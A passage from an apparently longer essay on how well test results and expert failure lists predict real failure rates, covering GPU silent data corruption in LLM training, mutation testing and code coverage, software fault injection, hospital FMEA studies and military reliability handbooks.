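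Beam tests can also measure the fault rate, which injection does not. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) uses beam tests on NVIDIA K40 GPUs to measure how often particular types of instruction produce errors. A second step estimates how often such an error corrupts a program's output. The beam measurements have wide error bars because one group of tests used a single GPU for about 15 hours.

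A beam measurement still differs from field data because it covers only faults caused by neutrons, and only on the hardware in the beam. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) warns that error rates for a processor design loaded onto a reprogrammable chip don't carry over to a purpose-built one. A few days in a beam also can't show how years of heavy use will affect a chip.

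### Defective chips that pass their tests

Some chips leave the factory with a permanent defect. Manufacturers apply electrical test patterns to every chip, and they use simulation to work out what share of a list of possible faults those patterns would detect. The usual entries on the list are stuck-at faults, in which a wire always carries a 0 or always carries a 1. The fault coverage $T$ is thus the score of a test suite on a failure catalogue. In *Defect Level as a Function of Fault Coverage* (1981), T. W. Williams and N. C. Brown derived a formula that turns this score into a forecast:

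$$DL = 1 - Y^{\,1-T}$$

$DL$ is the defect level, the share of shipped chips that are defective, and $Y$ is the yield, the share of manufactured chips that have no defect.

Suppose a chip has $n$ possible faults, and each is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chip has no faults with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is $Y$. The test detects $Tn$ of the possible faults, so a chip passes if it has none of those, which happens with probability $(1-p)^{Tn}$, or $Y^T$. The share of passing chips that have no faults is therefore $Y / Y^T = Y^{1-T}$, and the rest are defective.

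With a yield of 90% and a fault coverage of 99%, the formula gives $1 - 0.9^{0.01}$, or about 1,050 defective chips per million shipped. Raising fault coverage to 99.9% reduces this to about 105. The result depends on the share of undetected faults, as it does with the coverage factor.

This forecast is more complete than most catalogue scores because it includes the yield, which measures how common defects are. But it assumes that defects are independent and equally likely, and that the tests catch the same share of real defects as of listed faults. If the tests detect 99.9% of stuck-at faults but only 99% of real defects, the true defect level is ten times the forecast.

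Data centres provide a rough comparison. A chip can return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a software vendor's collection of summaries, gives Meta's figure as about one fault per thousand devices. That is close to the 1,050 per million in the example, but the match is not evidence for the formula, because neither company's figure comes with the chips' yield or fault coverage. Other values, such as a yield of 50% with a fault coverage of 99.86%, would give about the same defect level.

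The formula also describes chips on the day they ship, and many develop faults later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company. Only 25% of the problems appeared in tests before deployment. Another 25% appeared within two months, and 40% after about a year. The GPU vendor's analysis suggests that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance, which even a perfect factory test couldn't detect in advance.

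Later tests are not very reliable either. According to Zheng and colleagues, the industry's usual synthetic stress tests, such as repeated matrix multiplications, miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. They had more success replaying the exact training job that had gone wrong. Some defective GPUs produced an error in every replay, but at least one did so only about once in 100 million, and a short test will almost certainly miss a GPU like that.

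A few organisations have published how often silent corruption affects the training of large language models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or one incident per 1.9 million. Meta attributed 6 interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. The first two rates are within a factor of two of each other, although the first is based on incidents found by a special detector and the second on interrupted jobs. Both rates exclude undetected corruption.

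### Training language models on faulty machines

Most studies of how silent corruption affects training have used injected faults, but Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) used real ones in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that made all healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference therefore came from the faulty hardware. To see where errors began, they could also replace the faulty machine's intermediate results with the correct ones after each step of the calculation.

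The machines' error rates varied widely. In the most detailed test, three machines made no errors, while the worst got almost 3% of the values wrong in one part of the model. Another got fewer than one value in 100 trillion wrong. The errors also came in bursts. One machine computed correctly for 450 training steps before its model began to drift from the healthy copy.

Measuring the errors changed how often they occurred. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers compared results after each part of the calculation, but made them at every step when they compared less often. Ma and colleagues think the frequent comparisons left the processors less busy, and that these faults appear mainly under heavy load. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025), supports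 this. One machine made no errors when it trained a small model but did when the model's internal layers were twice as wide. Pei and colleagues suggest that the small model may not have used the faulty circuits or may not have kept the machine busy enough.

The usual simulated bit flip has none of these properties. The tester decides how many flips there will be and spreads them at random over the values and the training steps. In *TrainSDC*, for example, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupt 100,000 values at 1% of the training steps by flipping four random bits in each. Because they chose these numbers, their experiment can't show how often a real GPU would cause damage. But they also control exactly where each error goes, which nobody can do with a faulty machine, so they can find out which parts of a model are most vulnerable. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention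 the model pays to each earlier word, barely disturbed training at first but did the most lasting harm.

Injected errors can still resemble real ones in their effects. Ma and colleagues found that models trained on faulty machines ended up with different weights, usually without any visible change in the training loss, the measure of error tracked during training. But on some machines the loss suddenly jumped during adaptation to a new task, and one model scored zero on that task afterwards. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the GPU's matrix multiplications and produced both the jumps in loss and the lasting change in weights. However, Ma and colleagues injected no bit flips of their own, so there is no direct comparison of how often each effect occurs with real and injected faults.

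Researchers at NVIDIA have tried to make injected errors more realistic. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent stuck-at faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million corrupted values. Just over half had become zero. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary bit-flip errors involved a single bit, compared with 72 to 98% in an earlier study of CPUs. Only 1% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the two results that software can most easily recognise as wrong. A tool that flips one bit at a time would therefore miss most of these patterns. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) takes the same approach, using more than 6,000 error patterns from a simulation of NVIDIA's H100 to inject faults into language-model training.

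These patterns come from simulated defects rather than broken GPUs. Tung and colleagues ran short test programs whose output memory started as zeros. A fault that stopped a calculation left those zeros in place, which helps explain why so many wrong values were zero. They also removed faults that the test programs couldn't trigger, which in one case cut the list from 6,925 to 1,507. This saves computing time, but it makes the remaining faults more active than a random defect would be.

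The faults in these machines aren't a random sample of real faults either, because Ma and colleagues could study only machines that the cloud provider's tests had caught. If those tests miss as many defects as ByteDance's did, the sample overrepresents faults that show up readily relative to those that appear only in rare conditions.

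## Do seeded bugs and code coverage predict the bugs that reach users?

Software has no equivalent of a beam test, which speeds up the arrival of neutrons, because engineers can't speed up programmers' mistakes. Researchers instead plant artificial bugs in programs and compare them with bugs that programmers made by accident. Most of these comparisons suggest that test suites that catch more planted bugs also catch more real ones. Fewer studies follow programs after release, and their results conflict on whether better-tested code has fewer bugs in use. None of this work converts a test score into a failure rate.

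### Planting bugs to count the real ones

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed a way to estimate how many bugs a program contains. It resembles counting the fish in a lake by releasing some tagged ones and checking what share of a later catch has tags. An engineer plants (or "seeds") some bugs, and testers who don't know where they are test the program as usual. If the testers find 80% of the seeded bugs, the engineer assumes that they have also found 80% of the native ones, which were there already. This method, error seeding, gives the formula

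$$\text{estimated native bugs} = \text{native bugs found} \times \frac{\text{seeded bugs planted}}{\text{seeded bugs found}}.$$

Suppose the airline plants 50 bugs in its booking software, and the testers find 40 of them along with 32 native bugs. The estimated total is 32 × 50/40, or 40 native bugs, so 8 should remain. Because 50 is a small sample, the testers' true success rate with seeded bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, which would put the total number of native bugs between about 36 and 48.

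The estimate can be much further off if native bugs are harder to find than seeded ones. If the testers are half as likely to find a native bug as a seeded one, they have found only 40% of the native bugs, and the true total is 32/0.4, or 80. That leaves 48 native bugs in the program, six times as many as the engineer expects. The engineer can't detect the mistake from the test results, because the testers find 40 seeded and 32 native bugs in either case.

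Seeded bugs can also be harder to detect than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied eight C programs. One, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real bugs corrected during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller and contained bugs that ten people had written by hand and tried to make as realistic as possible. On average, 14% of test cases detected each real bug in Space, but only 3.5% detected each hand-seeded bug in the other programs.

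Seeds like these would make Mills's formula overestimate the number of native bugs. If the airline's testers found 32 of the 40 native bugs but only 20 of the 50 seeded ones, the formula would give an estimate of 80 native bugs.

But this study isn't enough reason to divide a seeding estimate by four. None of the eight programs had both real and hand-seeded bugs, so differences between the programs may explain part of the gap. The people who seeded the bugs had also discarded every bug that 350 or more of their test cases detected, about 38% of the original set, and another 18% that were too hard to find. Testers also run many test cases, which gives them many chances to catch the same bug. Suites of 100 test cases found 77% of the real bugs in Space on average, and between 63 and 93% of the hand-seeded ones, depending on the program. Whether an estimate is too high or too low therefore depends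 on how people chose the seeds.

Even a correct count wouldn't give a failure rate because, as in Adams's IBM data, some bugs cause failures far more often than others.

### Grading tests with mutants

Mutation testing uses planted bugs to grade the tests, not to count the remaining bugs. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the test suite on all of them. If at least one test fails on a mutant, the suite has "killed" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

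Suppose the airline charges a fee for changes made less than 24 hours before departure. The program checks whether `hours < 24`, and the tool changes this to `hours <= 24`. Tests that try 10 hours and 50 hours give the same results for the original and the mutant, so the mutant survives. A test at exactly 24 hours would kill it. The surviving mutant shows that this test is missing, whether or not the original program contains a bug.

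Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original program. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing the condition to "10 or more" makes no difference. No procedure can identify all such mutants automatically, so researchers often assume that any mutant that survives the developers' full test suite is one of them. In the five programs Inozemtseva and Holmes studied, this rule removed between 0.4% and 35% of the mutants. The absolute mutation score therefore depends heavily on this assumption, but two suites run on the same mutants can still be compared.

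Mutants are usually much simpler than real bugs. Developers who use them rely on the coupling effect, the idea that tests sensitive enough to catch many simple bugs should also catch most complicated ones. Andrews and colleagues found some support for this in the program Space. Random suites of 100 test cases killed 75% of the mutants on average and detected 77% of the real bugs, close enough for a researcher to use one figure in place of the other. Namin and Kakarla later repeated the work with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutants killed and real bugs detected in Space. Both results can be true, because the average detection rates can match even if the suites that kill the most mutants aren't the ones that detect the most real bugs.

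### How many real bugs have a matching mutant?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a larger test in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They searched the histories of five Java programs for bug fixes and found 1,179 candidates. They kept only the 357 bugs that they could reproduce with an automated test and separate from other code changes.

For each bug, the study compared pairs of test suites that differed by a single test. One suite missed the bug, while the other included a test that the developers had written to expose it. If mutants (seeded bugs) are a good substitute for real bugs, the better suite should also detect more mutants. It did in 362 of 480 pairs, or 75%. Some of these gains arose because the extra test ran new code. In the 258 pairs where it didn't, the better suite detected more mutants in 59%, and the average gain was small, at about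 2 mutants per bug.

Of the bugs, 73% had at least one coupled mutant, meaning one that a bug-exposing test killed and the earlier tests had missed. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 bugs by hand and thought better mutation rules could produce a matching mutant for 32 of them. The remaining 63 had no obvious match. Most of them came from a wrong algorithm that developers had to change or rewrite, and a tool that makes small changes to correct code is unlikely to reproduce that kind of mistake.

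Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and compared those that caught a given bug with those that didn't. Even when they counted only mutants in code that both suites ran, the suite that caught the bug tended to have the higher mutation score. The average probability of this ranged from 66 to 81% across programs, where 50% is chance. This is decent evidence that mutation scores can rank test suites written for the same program, but not that they can rank programs by how many bugs reach users, because a program with a high-scoring suite may have had many bugs to begin with.

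The percentage of bugs with a matching mutant also depends on what counts as a match. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad applied a stricter definition to 144 bugs from the same five projects. All the tests that exposed the real bug had to fail on the mutant for the same reasons, and no other test could fail. About 51% of the bugs had at least one such mutant. Only 9.92% of the 32,002 mutants met the standard, even though they were all in lines that the bug fixes had changed. The 9.92% is a poor guide to mutants in general, because a single mutation rule produced 58% of the mutants. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose a measure called probabilistic coupling, which estimates the chance that tests written to kill a set of mutants will also catch a given bug.

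### Mutation testing at Google

Google's developers see mutants while they review each other's code. The tool creates at most one mutant per line of changed code and reports some of those that survive the existing tests, up to seven per file. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues analysed six years of records, covering 14,730,562 mutants in 662,584 code changes, in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021). Developers changed more tests in files where the tool had more often reported mutants, and new mutants in those files became less likely to survive. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, but they checked several other explanations, such as larger code changes, and rejected them.

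Those 15 million mutants show how developers respond to the tool. To test whether mutants resemble real bugs, the researchers used a separate set of 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had recently fixed. They generated almost 400,000 mutants in the lines affected by the fixes and looked for those that the old tests missed but the tests accompanying the fix caught. They found at least one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. If the tool had reported one of these mutants when a developer wrote the buggy code, and the developer had responded with a good test, that test might have kept the bug out of the codebase.

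The 70% is close to the 73% that Just and colleagues found, even though Google's bugs came from four programming languages and a much larger codebase. The 70% is the share of bugs for which a warning would have been available, but forecasting bugs from the number of surviving mutants would require knowing how often a surviving mutant indicates a real bug. Petrović and colleagues also note that some of the bugs may not have been found by users, and they excluded 222 bugs because testing the mutants would have taken too much computing time.

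The researchers examined 50 of the 459 bugs without a matching mutant. For 23 of them, no obvious mutation rule could have produced a match. Some of these bugs involved subtle configuration changes, and others came from mistakes in a higher-level specification. Mutation testing can help check whether developers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right algorithm.

### Does code coverage measure anything useful?

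Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Teams often use it because it is easy to measure and understand. (Researchers later adapted the idea to neural networks as neuron coverage.) A test can't catch a bug in code it never runs, but running the code isn't enough to catch the bug. For example, a test that changes a booking without checking the new date covers the date-change code, but it would still pass if every date were wrong.

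Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how well coverage predicts the quality of a test suite. They took the developers' tests for five large Java programs and drew 1,000 random subsets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from each program, for a total of 31,000 test suites. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of seeded bugs (mutants) it detected.

Coverage and mutants killed were closely correlated when the size of the test suites was ignored. For the share of code statements covered, the correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, where 1 means that both measures put the suites in the same order. But bigger suites cover more code and also kill more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlations were mostly low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date and time library, they fell to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, they fell from 0.94 to between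 0.46 and 0.85. Using more demanding kinds of coverage, such as which branches of a decision the tests had taken, made little difference.

Whether to hold suite size fixed depends on the question. If a manager wants to know which of two existing suites for the same program is better, the relevant correlation is the one that ignores size, and it is high. Developers who must reach a coverage target will also have to write more tests, which may catch more bugs. Holding size fixed shows whether coverage adds information beyond the number of tests. For several of these programs, it added little. This is a reason not to make coverage a target, because developers can then add tests that run a lot of code and check almost nothing.

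The study is also limited because the "effectiveness" in its title means detecting mutants, and it used no real bugs. *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* (2019) sorts research on coverage by whether the outcome is mutants, bugs that developers corrected, or failures of the software itself. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite earlier evidence that mutants are a fair stand-in for real bugs, and the results of Just and colleagues partly support this. Still, a study that measures only mutants can't show what happens after release.

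### What happened after release

Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong (2009) studied problems reported from the field in two industrial projects, Microsoft's Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. In both, higher test coverage was associated with fewer field problems once they adjusted for the number of changes developers made before release. Coverage still had an effect after they accounted for other explanations, such as complex code and inexperienced developers. Testing effort rose exponentially with coverage, so the last few percentage points took by far the most effort.

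Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, instead found almost no correlation between test coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. They ran the tests for 100 open-source Java projects, whose coverage ranged from 0.1% to 93%, and counted the resolved or closed bugs reported against the same release of each project. The correlation across projects was −0.059, on a scale from −1 to 1, which could be due to chance. Across individual files it was −0.023, which was statistically significant because there were so many files, but too small to be of practical use.

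When Kochhar and colleagues divided each project's coverage by the complexity of its code, they did find a moderate correlation (−0.359). Projects with a higher ratio had fewer bugs. But large projects tend to have more complex code and more bugs, so this ratio may mostly distinguish large projects from small ones. The correlation disappeared when the researchers counted bugs per line of code instead of total bugs.

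Part of the disagreement comes from the adjustment that Mockus and colleagues made. According to Kochhar and colleagues, the unadjusted correlation between test coverage and field problems in the earlier study was slightly negative for Avaya and positive for Microsoft. The better-tested parts of Windows therefore had more field problems. Testing probably didn't cause them, since developers often write more tests for code they change a lot, and such code tends to have more bugs. An invented set of 200 files shows how this can reverse the apparent effect of testing.

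| Type of file | Well tested | Bugs per well-tested file | Poorly tested | Bugs per poorly tested file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often changed | 80 files | 8 | 20 files | 12 |
| Rarely changed | 20 files | 1 | 80 files | 2 |
| All files | 100 files | 6.6 | 100 files | 4 |

The well-tested files have fewer bugs in each of the first two rows, but 65% more across all the files, because most of them are in the group that developers change often. Anyone who used coverage alone to predict where users would find bugs would choose the wrong files.

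The two studies also differ in what they compared. Mockus and colleagues compared code within each of two products, so the code came from the same company and had broadly the same customers. Kochhar and colleagues compared 100 projects with different developers and users. A popular library with good tests may receive more bug reports than an obscure one with hardly any tests because more people use it, and the correlations Kochhar and colleagues report don't correct for differences in use.

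*Impact of Coverage on Bug Density* (2017) gives some evidence that coverage predicts where bugs occur within one product, the large commercial database SAP HANA. In 70 of 72 time segments, the code that the tests ran had fewer real bugs than it would have had if bugs were spread evenly. As with Windows, though, covered and uncovered code may differ in ways unrelated to the tests.

Together, these results make it reasonable to expect fewer field problems when a team improves a product's tests and everything else stays the same. They don't support using coverage to choose between two unrelated products. To forecast the number of problems, a team would need to fit a model to data from its own earlier releases, including the number of changes and the amount of use.

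### Injecting bugs into running software

Seeded bugs can also test how well the rest of a system handles a bug in one component. Engineers might put a bug in a database's storage code and see whether the database detects it and recovers without losing data. The result is a coverage factor like the one for hardware, and it depends on the same assumption that the seeded bugs resemble those that cause failures in the field.

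Early tools often failed this test because they were built to imitate hardware faults, by changing values in memory or altering instructions while a program ran. In *On the Emulation of Software Faults by Software Fault Injection*, presented at the DSN dependability conference in 2000, Madeira, Costa and Vieira compared real bugs with what a tool called Xception could reproduce. They concluded that Xception and similar tools couldn't emulate about 44% of software faults. Changing one number can fairly easily imitate a wrong value in an assignment, but not an incorrect algorithm, which may affect dozens of instructions.

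Duraes and Madeira tried to close this gap using the bug types they had found in open-source programs. They turned each type into a rule for a tool that searches a program's machine code for a suitable place and changes the code there. For example, to imitate a forgotten check, the tool finds the instructions that a compiler typically produces for an "if" statement and removes the test. The injected bugs are therefore similar in kind to the ones programmers make, and the tool does not need the source code.

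Deliberately injected bugs wouldn't necessarily survive until release. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million fault injection experiments on three real systems. The researchers ran the developers' regression tests, which check that existing functions still work, on versions of the software that each contained one injected bug. They judged a bug unrepresentative of those that reach users if the tests consistently detected it. By this criterion, up to 72% of the injected bugs were unrepresentative.

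A bug's location mattered as well as its type. A missing check can go unnoticed for years in a rarely used recovery routine but will cause failures at once in a function that every test uses. Natella and colleagues found that the share of representative bugs varied from file to file and function to function, and they proposed an automatic classifier to filter out unrepresentative bugs before the main experiment.

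Suppose, as an invented example, that a database recovers from 95% of the bugs that ordinary tests would catch but only 60% of those they would miss. If 72% of the injected bugs are ones that tests would catch, the experiment will show a recovery rate of about 85%. Users will mainly encounter bugs that tests miss, so the relevant rate is 60%. The database fails to recover from 40% of those bugs, more than two and a half times the roughly 15% that the experiment suggests.

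The criterion depends on the quality of the tests. If the developers had hardly any tests, almost every injected bug would pass as representative. An injected bug that survives the tests can still differ from real ones in how often users trigger it, so an experiment that gives every surviving bug equal weight doesn't produce a failure rate.

### Bugs that testers miss

Studies of field failures differ on how many better testing could have prevented. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017), Gazzola and colleagues analysed bug reports for five applications and judged about 70% of the faults to be intrinsically hard to detect before release. Testers can't reproduce every combination of settings, data, hardware and other software that users have. The finding also suggests that the mutation studies are biased, because they could include only bugs that an automated test reproduced.

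Yuan and colleagues were more optimistic in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014). They examined 198 failures that users had reported in five distributed systems, which spread their work over many computers. Of the catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users, 92% occurred because the software mishandled an error it had detected. Simple tests of the error-handling code, which developers often neglect because it rarely runs, could have exposed the bugs behind 58% of these failures.

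The two studies looked at different kinds of software, and Yuan and colleagues' percentages apply only to the most serious failures. It is also easier to see which test would have caught a bug after someone has diagnosed it. But the second study gives a good reason to inject faults even when we don't know how common they are. An injected timeout or lost connection forces the error-handling code to run, so testers can find its bugs before a real outage triggers them.

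Chaos engineering applies this approach to live systems. Its best-known tool is Chaos Monkey, which Netflix built to shut down randomly chosen servers while customers are using the service. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes how Netflix engineers use the method. They choose a measure of normal service, such as how many customers start a video each second, and predict that it will stay steady during a disturbance, such as server shutdowns or delayed messages. Then they cause the disturbance and compare the affected group with a control group. They run these experiments on the live system because a test environment can't fully reproduce its traffic and configuration.

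This removes one source of error, since the requests come from real customers in their real proportions. But engineers still choose which faults to inject and when, so a chaos experiment measures what happens after a fault occurs, not how often faults occur. For server shutdowns, a company can often get that frequency from its own records. If a service's servers fail 200 times a year and 2% of injected shutdowns interrupt customers, the company can expect server failures to cause about four interruptions a year, provided that natural failures resemble the injected ones. It has no such records for software bugs that nobody has discovered.

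## Do experts' lists of failure modes match the failures that occur?

Engineers who run chaos experiments inject faults they already know about, and many industries similarly ask experts to list the ways a product or process could fail. In hospitals, these lists can be checked against the incidents that staff report. In three such comparisons, 34 to 41% of reported incidents were of kinds the experts hadn't listed. Makers of military electronics calculated failure rates from lists of parts, and one product failed 218 times as often as predicted. AI safety benchmarks are also mostly lists of failures that somebody expected. When researchers compared four of them, they found no sign that the benchmarks ranked models in the same order.

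### Failure mode and effects analysis, step by step

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) has long been common in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual steps:

1. A team with varied expertise draws a flowchart of the process.
2. For each part of the flowchart, the team lists the failure modes (the ways it could go wrong) with their causes and effects.
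3. The team gives each failure mode a score for severity, occurrence and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means that staff would probably not notice the failure in time.
4. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.
5. The team ranks the failure modes by this number and recommends changes, usually starting at the top.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes how seven staff members at a British cancer centre listed 36 ways in which radiotherapy for lung cancer could go wrong. They scored each failure for severity, occurrence and detectability, and multiplied the scores to get a risk priority number. Positioning the patient up to 5 mm away from the right place scored 4, 9 and 7, so its number was 252, the fourth highest. Treating the wrong patient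 had the maximum severity of 10 but scored 2 for both occurrence and detectability, so its number was 40 and it ranked 31st.

Gilmore and Rowbottom consider this ranking dangerous and prefer to sort by severity first. When they do, only four of the ten highest-ranked failure modes stay in the top ten.

### Why the risk priority number isn't a failure rate

The risk priority number isn't a failure rate, because it also depends on how bad the failure is. The occurrence score isn't a rate either, because its steps are uneven. On the scale that Shebl and colleagues used, a 5 means one occurrence every six months and a 9 means one every three to four days. A failure scored 9 is therefore about 50 times as frequent as one scored 5, but its risk priority number is only 80% higher if their other scores are the same.

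Shebl and colleagues point out that scores of this kind only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying it by another score has no clear meaning. For example, with severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 and scores of 8, 3 and 8 both multiply to 192. Raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

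The team could calculate a rate from the estimates behind the scores. At the cancer centre, an occurrence score of 9 meant that the small positioning error would happen 2 to 5% of the time, and a detectability score of 7 meant a 10% chance that nobody would notice it. Multiplying these gives an unnoticed error 0.2 to 0.5% of the time, a forecast that someone could check. But it would still be based on guesses. When the seven staff members first scored 34 failure modes separately, their scores for half of the modes differed by more than 5 points on at least one of the three scales.

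### Comparing the lists with recorded incidents

Shebl and colleagues checked two FMEAs that teams from two English teaching hospitals had carried out in 2009. Both covered the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers searched the hospitals' database for incidents from the previous three years and found 22 within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed. Of the nine that were not, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

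These incidents had all happened before the teams met, yet the teams left out the most common problem in their own hospitals' records.

Gilmore and Rowbottom made the same comparison for lung radiotherapy and cite a similar one by Yang and colleagues for a high-precision form of radiotherapy.

| Process | Reported incidents | Not on the experts' list | Share not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics (Shebl and colleagues) | 22 | 9 | 41% |
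| Lung radiotherapy (Gilmore and Rowbottom) | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| High-precision radiotherapy (Yang and colleagues) | 33 | 13 | 39% |

The percentages are close, but the samples are small. With only 22 incidents, the true share for the antibiotics could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 61%.

Of the 13 lung radiotherapy incidents that the experts hadn't listed, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were occasions when staff didn't take a required image. Gilmore and Rowbottom say that their team had mostly discussed people doing the wrong thing and had paid little attention to people doing nothing or acting late. The omitted antibiotic doses fit this pattern. Experts probably overlook such failures because they work from a flowchart of the steps staff are supposed to take, so they ask how each step could go wrong and easily forget that it might not happen at all.

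Unlisted failures also limit any forecast based on the list. The cancer centre treated 750 lung patients in the two years that the incident reports cover, so it had about 5.1 reported incidents per 100 patients. Even if the team had known the exact rate of every failure on its list, it would have predicted only 3.3. The other 1.7 came from unlisted failures, which are the uncatalogued term in the exposure equation.

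The incident reports are also incomplete. Staff at the cancer centre file them voluntarily, and physicists and radiographers filed all 38, though doctors probably saw problems too. This makes it hard to judge the experts' estimates of frequency. The antibiotic teams expected most of the failures they listed to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported matching incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or many incidents may have gone unreported.

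The share of incidents on the list also depends on how broadly the team words its entries. Gilmore and Rowbottom's list has one entry for a treatment plan that the machine can't deliver, although several different mistakes can produce such a plan. Other hospitals' lists for radiosurgery, another high-precision treatment, range from 86 to 409 entries. A few very broad entries could cover every incident, but they would give staff little idea of what to fix.

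### Do two groups of experts list the same risks?

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested whether two methods would find the same risks in one service, a group of London clinics for people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five people spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. Another five, with matching jobs, spent two hours on a method called SWIFT, which asks "what if" questions about each task. Both groups had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the service.

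The FMEA group listed 72 risks and the SWIFT group 61. Only 16 of the 72 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and 14 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these 12 had a full match, and seven had no match at all.

The groups differed in method, members and time, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the disagreement. But Potts and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Shebl's team had two groups apply FMEA to the same process. Those groups too identified few of the same risks, and they disagreed about how severe the shared risks were.

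The overlap between two groups' lists can be used to estimate how many risks neither group found, much as biologists estimate a fish population from the share of tagged fish in a second catch. Counting each partial match as half, the FMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks. If the 72 risks it found were also 37% of all risks, the total would be about 195. Potts and colleagues use a slightly different formula and get 190. The two groups together found about 110, so by their estimate both groups missed roughly 80.

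This estimate assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. If some are obvious to everyone, the lists overlap more and the estimated total is too low. If the two methods draw attention to different kinds of risk, the estimated total is too high.

The estimate also excludes risks that neither group had reason to discuss. The diagram covered only tasks that the service controlled. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling, even though the clinics take blood samples.

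### Predicting failure rates from a handbook

An FMEA team has to guess how often things fail. Electronics engineers have often looked it up instead, in a US military handbook called MIL-HDBK-217, which gives failure rates for individual parts. The engineer starts with a part's base rate and multiplies it by factors for such things as temperature, quality and environment:

$$\lambda_{\text{part}} = \lambda_{\text{base}} \times \pi_{\text{temperature}} \times \pi_{\text{quality}} \times \pi_{\text{environment}} \times \dots$$

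Adding the parts' failure rates gives a predicted failure rate for the product. If a radio has 500 parts and each fails once per million hours, the radio should fail 500 times per million hours, or once every 2,000 hours on average. Engineers call this average the mean time between failures. Unlike a risk priority number, it can be checked against the failures that occur in use.

In *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to a US National Research Council report, Peter, Das and Pecht (2015) collected evidence on how well such predictions had worked. They weren't neutral, because they support a rival approach that models the physical causes of failure, but much of their evidence comes from other people's measurements.

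One example is a test of radios from nine suppliers that were competing for a US military contract in 1987.

| Supplier | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours between failures | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
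| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

The highest predicted time between failures was less than four times the lowest, but the best radio actually lasted 135 times as long between failures as the worst. Suppliers D and E had the same prediction, but D's radio lasted 12 times as long between failures as E's.

Jais, Werner and Das (2013) made a wider comparison for the US Army in *Reliability Predictions*. (Das also co-wrote the critique.) They asked defence agencies for the predicted and demonstrated reliability of systems ranging from communications devices to missile launchers. Peter and colleagues report that the predicted time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times what the systems achieved in tests or in use.

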